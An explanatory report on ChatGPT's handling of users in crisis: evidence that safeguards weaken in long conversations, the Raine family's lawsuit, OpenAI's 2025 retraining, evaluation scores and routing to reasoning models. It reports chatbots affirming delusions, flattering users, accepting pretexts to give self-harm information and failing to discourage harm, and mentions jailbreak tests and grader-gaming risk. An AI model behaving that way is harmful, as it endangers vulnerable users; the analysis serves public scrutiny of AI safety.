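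Even these data can overstate or understate the effect of conversation length. The simulated patients in *The Slow Drift of Support* begin with everyday stress and move towards riskier topics, so the hazard could rise because the later messages are harder to handle safely. But if some conversations are much riskier than others, the risky ones fail early and drop out of the count, which makes the remaining ones look safer over time. The cleanest test compares responses to the same message after a short history and after a long one.

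For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took passages of up to 20 messages from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm, and had newer models answer the users' messages again. For GPT-5.4, they also restored up to several hundred of the messages that had preceded each passage. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its answers without the extra history and 41.1% with 350 more messages. The two figures may not cover the same passages, since only passages from late in a long conversation had 350 earlier messages to restore.

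Moore and colleagues also controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way in the chat. Each additional 100 messages still lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 discouraged harm, to the user or to others, by about 4 percentage points, so imitation of earlier answers cannot be the whole explanation. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which is evidence against sycophancy building up steadily, at least in this model.

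This is the most direct evidence that a protective behaviour weakens with length, but the passages on discouraging self-harm came from only six people. The researchers also tested the models without ChatGPT's memory feature and did not repeat the length test on GPT-4o. Longer histories made GPT-5.4 less likely to steer people away from danger, but did not clearly make it more likely to facilitate harm.

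## Does conversation length explain what happened to Adam Raine?

Conversation length can explain only part of what Matthew and Maria Raine allege. They say their son exchanged hundreds of messages a day with ChatGPT in his last weeks, the kind of use in which OpenAI said its safeguards may weaken. But they also allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange, which conversation length can't explain. No turn-by-turn analysis of his chats appears to be public, so the evidence consists of the family's allegations, the documents they cite and OpenAI's reply.

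### Two uses of one admission

The Raines amended their lawsuit on 22 October 2025. Their lawyers said the amendment changes the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, Time). The Raines will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

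OpenAI's admission in its August post helps the Raines argue that the company knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations. They quote it in the *First Amended Complaint* and argue that OpenAI kept ChatGPT on the market despite knowing this. But they go beyond the post when they write that OpenAI acknowledged multi-turn conversations as the way people actually use ChatGPT. The passage they quote describes short exchanges as the common ones.

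They accept that the way safeguards weaken in long conversations is "certainly an issue with ChatGPT", but they call the degradation narrative "a distraction". They argue that the real problem is that OpenAI deliberately removed a clear rule against engaging with users on self-harm.

The two arguments are compatible, since a company can know about one defect while another causes most of the harm, but they imply different causes. If degradation was mainly responsible, OpenAI failed to fix or disclose a weakness in its safety training. ChatGPT would have been dangerous even without that weakness if the rule change was mainly responsible. The Raines connect the two at one point, alleging that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to keep conversations going even after its safeguards had deteriorated, which would mean the rule change caused harm by prolonging conversations.

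### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Raines' argument about policy rests on three OpenAI documents.

| Document | On harmful content | On continuing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Nothing in the passage the Raines reproduce |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" |
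| Model Spec, February 2025 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should never change or quit the conversation" |

The 2022 guidelines list self-harm among several kinds of inappropriate content that a user might request, and call for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". That rule is narrower than the categorical ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. A request for instructions would clearly fall under the rule, but a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is not asking for such content.

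OpenAI wrote the guidelines for the people who rate sample answers during training, as it explained in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) when it released part of them. ChatGPT generalises from those ratings rather than executing the guidelines as a program, so a guideline makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. The page in the complaint looks authentic, since Fortune (2023) reported the same date and quoted the same wording on hate speech when the guidelines came out.

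The Raines have better support from the OpenAI safety employee who described an earlier version of ChatGPT that gave a hotline and went no further. So some kind of cut-off seems to have existed, whatever the guidelines required. It is less clear when it ended. The Raines say it ended on 8 May 2024, five days before the release of GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond with supportive, empathic language. If so, the change began more than a year before GPT-4o.

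The May 2024 text also probably didn't cause GPT-4o's behaviour at launch. It was a first draft, and OpenAI wrote in the *Model Spec* (2024) that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of the text drew on documents already used in training. The line about not quitting the conversation may have described existing practice, or may have influenced only later versions of GPT-4o. Adam Raine became a regular user in September 2024, so the later versions are the relevant ones.

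Both versions of the Model Spec rank the ban on enabling self-harm above the guidance on continuing to talk. In the 2024 draft, the ban is a rule that neither users nor developers can override, and OpenAI illustrates it with a refusal to give advice on suicide. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the ban has "Platform" authority, the highest level. The guidance on mental health conversations has only "User" authority, so a user's instructions can change that guidance.

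The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, but the 2024 draft of the rules had no list by that name. OpenAI created one in 2025 and put the self-harm ban in a different section, on risky situations, with its own heading. The people training the model may have taken the new position as a sign of lower priority, but the ban's wording did not change. OpenAI also added that ChatGPT should always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help.

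Another difficulty is that the Raines themselves allege that ChatGPT was already giving Adam dangerous information by January 2025, before the February revision.

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the rules were contradictory because they required ChatGPT both to keep a conversation going and not to encourage self-harm. A model can do both, as in OpenAI's 2025 example, where ChatGPT declines to give a suicidal user the information requested, provides a helpline number and offers to keep listening. The most dangerous answers the Raines describe would have broken OpenAI's rules in all three documents. The instruction to continue can explain why the conversations went on, but not why ChatGPT gave those answers.

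The 2024 draft's instruction to assume that users have good intentions may have done more to produce the answers themselves. The Raines allege that ChatGPT once resisted a question and provided crisis resources, then answered it one message later, after Adam gave an innocent reason for asking. A model trained to assume good intentions might accept such a reason despite everything he had told it before. This failure took a single turn, so it would be a poor example of safeguards weakening gradually.

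### The case for staying in the conversation

OpenAI chose not to cut users off partly because experts had advised it to continue the dialogue. In October 2025 it described ChatGPT as a potential "supportive space" where users can work through their emotions before turning to friends, family or a professional. The thinking is that people who reveal suicidal thoughts may feel rejected and tell nobody else if they are immediately turned away, and may be more willing to accept a referral if they feel heard.

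OpenAI followed this reasoning closely in the 2025 Model Spec. Its examples of bad answers to a suicidal user include one that changes the subject and one that gives a helpline number and says ChatGPT is not a therapist.

The Raines cite an open letter of 17 September 2025 from a group of clinicians. The letter urged that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately say that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, then direct the user to a trusted person or the 988 hotline.

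The disagreement is partly about what a chatbot can do. A counsellor who keeps a caller talking can judge the danger and bring in other people. OpenAI had described no comparable way for ChatGPT to bring in help when Adam Raine was using it. It first described a team that reviews signs of self-harm by teenagers in September 2025, months after his death. The argument for letting such a conversation run for hundreds of turns also assumes that the answers remain good throughout, which OpenAI admitted it could not ensure. That argument gets weaker the more ChatGPT's safeguards degrade with length.

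### What the alleged figures can show

The Raines allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew steeply in his last months.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time on ChatGPT | Under an hour a day (December 2024) | Nearly four hours a day (March 2025) |
| Messages he sent | A few dozen a day (January 2025) | More than 300 a day (April 2025) |
| Messages flagged for self-harm content | Two or three a week (December 2024) | More than 20 a week (April 2025) |

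According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT together exchanged more than 650 messages a day at the peak. If half were his, that is about 325 turns a day.

These figures support the length explanation more than any of the other allegations do. But they are daily totals, and OpenAI's warning was about a single conversation that keeps growing. The Raines do not give the length of individual chats, so a day with 325 turns could contain one long chat or thirty short ones.

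ChatGPT's memory feature makes the distinction less sharp. The Raines allege that it had recorded Adam's age and how heavily he relied on ChatGPT, so a new chat did not start from nothing. These stored details could have helped the model identify a vulnerable user. They could also have made it more agreeable from the first message, as memory profiles did for three of the five models Jain and colleagues tested.

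Even if safeguards did not weaken during long conversations, more turns would mean more chances for an unsafe answer. If each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, a day of 325 turns would have a 28% chance of including at least one. But that rate would produce only occasional unsafe answers, and the Raines allege a pattern that lasted for months.

Adam's daily messages and the number flagged each week both rose roughly tenfold, so the share of his messages that raised a flag may have barely changed. Ostrovsky reported a tenfold increase in the fraction of conversations relating to self-harm, but in their complaint the Raines allege a tenfold increase in the number of messages containing such language and don't say that the share rose. Neither figure measures whether ChatGPT's safeguards weakened, because neither counts its unsafe answers.

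The Raines also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This proves little by itself, because referring someone to a suicide hotline presumably counts as a mention.

### Detection without intervention

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. This is the best evidence for a failure to act on detection, and that failure does not depend on conversation length. A system that escalated a case after one very high score would have done so at any point in the conversation.

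The Raines point out that OpenAI enforced its limits on other subjects. For example, ChatGPT declined to reproduce a copyrighted book and refused to make an image of a public figure for Adam. But refusing a single request is different from ending a conversation or alerting someone. Also, a high score on a message from a person in despair is evidence that the message needed a good reply, not that the reply was bad.

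How much the scores prove depends on where they came from. The Raines present them as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but do not explain how they obtained them. OpenAI also offers the tool they name, the Moderation API, to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show that OpenAI could have detected the danger, but not that it did. The Raines are more cautious about analysis of whole conversations, writing only that it "would have revealed" the warning signs.

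The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the complaint. OpenAI therefore had no detection to act on in this case. If the classifier evaluated the image alone, it lacked the earlier messages that made the image's meaning clear.

Sycophancy fits the tone that the Raines describe from the beginning. They allege two responses that did not require a long conversation: ChatGPT explored Adam's feelings with him when he first wrote about them in late 2024, without suggesting a mental health professional, and it later backed down when he made light of an injury.

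The strongest evidence against length as the main cause is the Raines' claim that ChatGPT often gave no warnings, "not even in a first exchange". They give no count, and the phrase could refer to the start of a new chat, when ChatGPT's memory of older chats was already affecting its answers. Even so, their allegations suggest that the model was too agreeable early on and that the monitoring never intervened. OpenAI's instruction to keep talking then gave both faults more time to do harm. Length probably made matters worse, but if the Raines' account is accurate, shorter conversations would not have been safe either.

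### OpenAI's defence

In its answer to the court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI argued that he had told ChatGPT of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI listed "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes.

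OpenAI does not mention long conversations in the passages that these outlets quote, or in its public statement of the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In that statement, OpenAI wrote that the original complaint included selective portions of the chats that needed more context, and that it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. OpenAI's silence about conversation length is understandable in a defendant, because it would have had to concede that the safeguards failed in order to argue that they had weakened over time.

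OpenAI's total of 100 referrals does not show whether ChatGPT's safeguards degraded, because it does not show when the referrals occurred. Less frequent referrals as Adam's use increased would be consistent with degradation, but a steady rate until April would mean that ChatGPT's trained response persisted through hundreds of messages a day. An answer could also include a referral and still be unsafe. The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to information it should have withheld.

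OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, which is a question for the court. It is less relevant to whether the safeguards worked, because they are meant to protect people who are already at risk.

A researcher with the full transcripts could answer much of this by checking whether the risk per turn rose as the chats grew longer. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

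### The litigation in December 2026

In early 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine case with about a dozen similar suits, despite objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He paused the cases until a trial judge took over, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported.

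By late July, there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases, which now also name Microsoft as a defendant (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

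Eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) noted that the states' suits share the same lawyers and large identical passages, and counted five new private suits that week. On 1 December, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

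The later suits add little direct evidence that safeguards weaken with length, and some point to a different cause. Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur with no history of mental illness, alleges in his *Amended Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT drew him into delusions in May 2025, after nearly two years of ordinary use. Jacob Irwin, an American cybersecurity worker, alleges in his *Amended Complaint* (2025) that after two useful years ChatGPT began to affirm endlessly that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and that he developed a delusional disorder as a result. Both men allege that the product changed without warning, which suggests a new model or feature more than a gradual decline within one chat. The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, concerns repetition over a much shorter period. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing"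 came up 32 times in three sessions. A chatbot that continues the patterns in its own earlier answers could produce such repetition within a few long sittings.

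## How was ChatGPT retrained to respond to distress?

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis before it answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version recognises signs of distress more accurately and helps to calm a conversation and direct the user to real-world help. OpenAI explained the work on 27 October in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and gave more detailed test scores in an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

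The retraining covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI reported large improvements in all three areas, but its headline figures measure how closely the answers follow the company's own guides. Clinicians who compared the new answers with GPT-4o's found smaller gains.

### Written guides and clinicians

OpenAI described a five-step process. It maps the kinds of harm that could occur, measures them, asks outside experts to review its definitions, changes the model or the product, and then measures again.

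Most of the retraining depended on detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each one describes what one kind of sensitive conversation looks like and which answers are ideal or undesired. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships or obligations. OpenAI used the guides to teach the model and to track its performance.

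OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not create a separate category for depression, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers to sample messages, some analysed or rated the model's answers, and some gave general advice. OpenAI did not say how many did each job, so the number who judged the new model is unknown.

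OpenAI wrote little about the training in its post, only that it "post-trains" the model, which means training it further after it has learned from large amounts of text. Companies commonly do this by having the model imitate good answers, by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly, or both. The method matters because if OpenAI rewarded the model with the same automated graders that it later used for testing, the model could have learned to satisfy them without becoming equally good at helping people.

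### What OpenAI now wants ChatGPT to write

The examples in OpenAI's post show only new answers. The edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published the same day shows good answers beside bad ones, which makes the intended change easier to see.

In one example, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The bad answer agrees that this makes perfect sense and asks whether it happens more on certain channels. The good answer acknowledges that the user has noticed a strong link, explains that the mind can find meaning in coincidences, and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts.

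The user then says the experience is becoming stressful and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. OpenAI now marks the previously good answer as having "minor issues" because it does not address the distress. In the preferred answer, ChatGPT declines to supply reasons, says that stress can cause such experiences, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives crisis contacts. The bad answer, which invents hidden microphones and satellites, is an extreme version of what Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege in their lawsuits.

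In another example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland the next day. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and its sample answer includes no flights. That could protect someone in a manic episode, but a traveller who is only excited might find it condescending. The more readily ChatGPT reacts to possible signs of mania, the more often it will mistake excitement for mania.

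OpenAI's examples also differ in how firmly they contradict a delusion. In the newscaster example, ChatGPT never says outright that the belief is false. In the blog post, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT replies that "no aircraft or outside force" can do that. Either approach may be reasonable.

When users show emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the new answers encourage contact with other people. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* called this a shift from OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. The change is only partial, since ChatGPT also says in the same answer that it "can be here anytime".

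### Three measures of improvement

To evaluate the new model, OpenAI estimated how often answers in real conversations fell short of the company's guides, asked clinicians to rate answers in difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
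| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Automated compliance score, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated compliance score, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI's headline claim that it had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80% comes from the figures in the first row. These figures come closest to ordinary use, but they are relative, and OpenAI did not give the rate before or after the update. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%. The figure for suicide and self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI introduced "additional safeguards", so the retraining may not account for the whole reduction.

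The clinicians' ratings, which don't depend on an automated grader, show a smaller improvement. They are not directly comparable with the other results because they use GPT-4o as the baseline instead of the August version of GPT-5, but that baseline should, if anything, have made the improvement look bigger. If the 25% reduction OpenAI claimed for GPT-5 in August and the later 65% reduction both applied to the same conversations, the new model would give about 74% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians found 39% fewer for psychosis and mania. They were rating especially hard conversations, so the results do not contradict each other, but the clinicians' figures are a better guide to how the model handles difficult cases.

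The automated scores improved most. The share of non-compliant answers fell by about 89% for psychosis and mania (from 73% to 8%), about 94% for emotional reliance, and about 61% for suicide and self-harm. Clinicians, however, saw the largest improvement in suicide and self-harm, the category that improved least in the automated tests. The different baselines could explain this discrepancy, but OpenAI did not publish the clinicians' ratings of the August version needed to confirm it.

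The addendum has more exact scores. On mental health, which here means isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, the August version scored 0.273 and its successor 0.926. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. These seem to be the same tests as in the blog post, but in the post OpenAI describes the scores as the share of answers that comply with "desired behavior". In the addendum it calls them not_unsafe scores, a lower standard that even an unhelpful answer can meet.

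The suicide scores in the addendum do not match those in the post, so they probably come from different tests. The score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for conversations in which users express an intent to harm themselves, and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions. The new model therefore still broke OpenAI's policy in 11% of its answers to the hardest requests for instructions.

Scores also improved in areas mostly unrelated to distress, such as sexual exploitation and threatening harassment, so the October update probably changed more than the answers to people in crisis. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44.

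### What the scores leave out

OpenAI built the new tests, like its other Production Benchmarks, around situations its existing models handled poorly, so the August version's score of 0.273 doesn't measure how well it handled ordinary conversations.

Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. A test made up entirely of the first model's failures would score that model 0% and the second 100%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme. The estimates from real use don't have this problem, and they also show a large fall in failures, so the improvement is unlikely to be just a product of the test.

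Another problem is that OpenAI itself decided what a good answer was. It wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them, and used automated graders to check whether the model did. The clinicians' ratings are only partly independent evidence, because other members of the same network, and possibly some of the raters, had written ideal answers for the project. OpenAI did not say whether the raters knew which model had written each answer.

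Clinicians also disagreed about what a good answer is. OpenAI reported that they reached the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71–77% of the time. That sounds high, but two people choosing at random would often agree as well. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the clinicians considered half of the answers undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI did not report the share of answers considered undesirable, but described the reliability as "fair".

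This makes the automated scores look more precise than they are. A grader can apply a guide consistently even where clinicians would disagree about what should be in it. A score of 92% means the grader accepted 92% of the answers, and a panel of psychiatrists might well have accepted fewer.

All of these measures cover ChatGPT's answers rather than what happened to the people who received them, such as whether they called a helpline, spoke to a friend or felt less desperate the next day. Apart from claiming over 95% reliability in longer conversations, OpenAI also did not break the results down by conversation length, so most of them cannot show whether retraining made the safeguards hold up better in long conversations.

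Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI made the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard safety review before a release. Repeating the tests matters because models do not stay in use for long. OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the same day as GPT-4o, so the October scores are for a model that ChatGPT no longer uses.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a broader, openly available test, made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that most tests in the field had focused on emergencies and used "broad, predefined criteria". The October 2025 tests fit that description too. The new test also covers more ordinary conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship.

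### How many users show signs of crisis

The October post also contained OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are.

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had reported 700 million weekly users in August, so 0.15% is about a million people a week. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and the same rate would mean more than 1.5 million people. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". The percentage is small, but if ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer to one in a hundred of the people in the suicide row, about 10,000 people would get one each week at the August user count.

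The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. People who hint at their distress without stating it may therefore be missing from the 0.15%. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

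OpenAI acknowledged that rare events are hard to count. If 0.15% of users showed explicit signs, a hypothetical detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would flag about 0.235% of all users. More than four in ten of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or explain how it had allowed for them, but it warned that the estimates could change materially.

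The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people may already have had suicidal thoughts before mentioning them to it. The estimates are more useful for showing the scale of the task, because they mean that people in danger use ChatGPT all the time.

### Changes to the Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 27 October 2025, more than three weeks after the model update. It said the revision made some of its "longstanding goals more explicit". The new text therefore describes what OpenAI was already training for, and is not a good explanation for the October scores.

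OpenAI extended the ban on encouraging self-harm to cover encouraging delusions and mania. ChatGPT should accept what a user feels without endorsing an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. It should also respond with the same care when context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, even if they have not mentioned suicide. The last rule addresses a failure the Raines allege, in which ChatGPT accepted an innocent explanation despite everything Adam had told it.

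A new section, "Respect real-world ties", forbids relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human contact. Both rules have "Root" authority, as OpenAI had named the highest level in September, so users cannot turn them off by asking ChatGPT to be their only confidant. OpenAI left the gentler guidance on mental health conversations at the lower "User" level and kept the sentence the Raines object to most, that ChatGPT "should never change or quit the conversation".

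The clinicians who signed the open letter of 17 September had asked for an immediate disclaimer and referral instead. OpenAI did not adopt this, and it still marked a similar answer as bad in its October examples. OpenAI reported in its post that clinicians found the new model more appropriate and consistent, but those clinicians had all worked with the company.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, ChatGPT should refuse to take part in role-play involving self-harm or to help a teenager conceal harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the teenage version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

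The largest rewrite came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI presented the change as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That could easily apply to someone in distress, but Newsroom America mentions no specific change to the guidance on mental health.

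Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them philosophically and practically similar, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. He regretted that OpenAI had removed passages on kindness and loving humanity as though they were matters of style. The overall similarity between the versions makes a reversal on distress seem unlikely, but it doesn't show that every sentence of the earlier guidance survived.

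Two of the additions could affect people in crisis. OpenAI now gives the model detailed guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. This might help it connect an ambiguous question with something the person disclosed days earlier, but it could also encourage sycophancy. OpenAI partly anticipated this by adding that the model should not adopt a point of view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. However, OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

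## What does routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models achieve?

While retraining its default model, OpenAI also changed which model answers people in distress. In its plan of 2 September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send conversations in which its system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, even if the user had picked another model. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast models and reasoning models based on the conversation.

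In OpenAI's later tests, the reasoning model scored as safer than the fast default model used that September. But reasoning models were the main destination for sensitive messages only briefly. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these messages to the retrained GPT-5 Instant instead. The same test scores suggest this change was better for some users in crisis and worse for others.

OpenAI was testing the routing system by 28 September, when the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley said that the router works on one message at a time, any switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. If someone using GPT-4o writes that they feel hopeless and the router detects this, another model answers that message, but GPT-4o may answer the next one.

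Turley said the other model could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive conversations. The Decoder reported that users had found one variant labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". It also noted that the trigger for switching models had widened from acute distress, in OpenAI's first description, to what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics".

### Reasoning over written rules

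OpenAI preferred reasoning models because of how it trains them. Most safety training shows a model many examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the model the rules directly.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It adds the relevant safety rules to a set of sample requests, and a model reasons about those rules before answering. OpenAI filters the results, removes the rules from the requests, and trains the model on what is left, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the last stage, a grader with access to the rules rewards good answers.

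A model trained this way can work out which rule applies before it replies. That could plausibly help someone in distress, because the model can first connect an ambiguous question with something the person wrote earlier.

But OpenAI's published evidence for the method came mainly from tests on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules) and on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. The tests compared o1 with GPT-4o and models from two rival companies. In one example, a user encodes a request about untraceable payments, and o1 recognizes the trick. OpenAI reported that the training also carried over well to unfamiliar situations, but it did not mention long emotional conversations. A person sinking into a delusion may never make a forbidden request or try to trick the model.

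### What the GPT-5.1 card shows

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) provides a more relevant comparison, with not_unsafe scores for GPT-5-thinking and for GPT-5 Instant before and after the October update.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.959 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.979 |
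| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.466 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.974 |

GPT-5-thinking did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every test here, so the September plan made sense for users of the default model. The table has no scores for GPT-4o, whose users were among those who objected most to routing.

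In its release notes, OpenAI justified the 3 October change by saying that GPT-5 Instant had caught up with GPT-5 Thinking on such questions and would respond faster. But the two models' November scores were not equal. When users expressed an intent to harm themselves, GPT-5 Instant broke OpenAI's policy in 10.7% of its answers and GPT-5-thinking in 4.1%. On mental health, GPT-5 Instant broke it in 5.6% of its answers and GPT-5-thinking in 53.4%.

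The notes to the table help explain the split. OpenAI marks mental health and emotional reliance as tests introduced with the October update. It had trained the October version of GPT-5 Instant specifically for such conversations, while GPT-5-thinking was an older model. Reasoning about rules helps only if the model has learned the right ones, and GPT-5-thinking may have learned much more about refusing self-harm instructions than about responding to delusions. The way OpenAI selected its test cases could also exaggerate the older model's weakness.

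The best destination therefore depends on what kind of distress the router detects. By OpenAI's October estimates, messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, emotional attachment, and psychosis or mania occur in a ratio of about 5 to 3 to 1. With that mix and the failure rates in the table (using self-harm intent for the suicidal messages), the results would be:

| Destination | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
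| GPT-5-thinking for all messages | 14% |
| October GPT-5 Instant for all messages | 7% |
| GPT-5-thinking for suicidal messages, GPT-5 Instant for the rest | 3% |

These percentages are far higher than the rates in ordinary use, because the test cases are unusually hard. The ranking also weights every unsafe answer equally. If an unsafe answer to a suicidal user were more than about three times as harmful as the others, GPT-5-thinking would be the better single choice. Splitting the messages between models by type of distress would avoid that trade-off, but the router would have to tell the types apart, and some people show more than one.

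OpenAI's test results do not always match its measurements of live use. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812) but did better in an early trial with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. The tests use the hardest conversations, so a model can evidently score lower on them and still do better in typical ones.

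### Comparing scores across cards

The same model's scores also change from one card to the next. OpenAI had published results for the same two versions of GPT-5 Instant in its October addendum.

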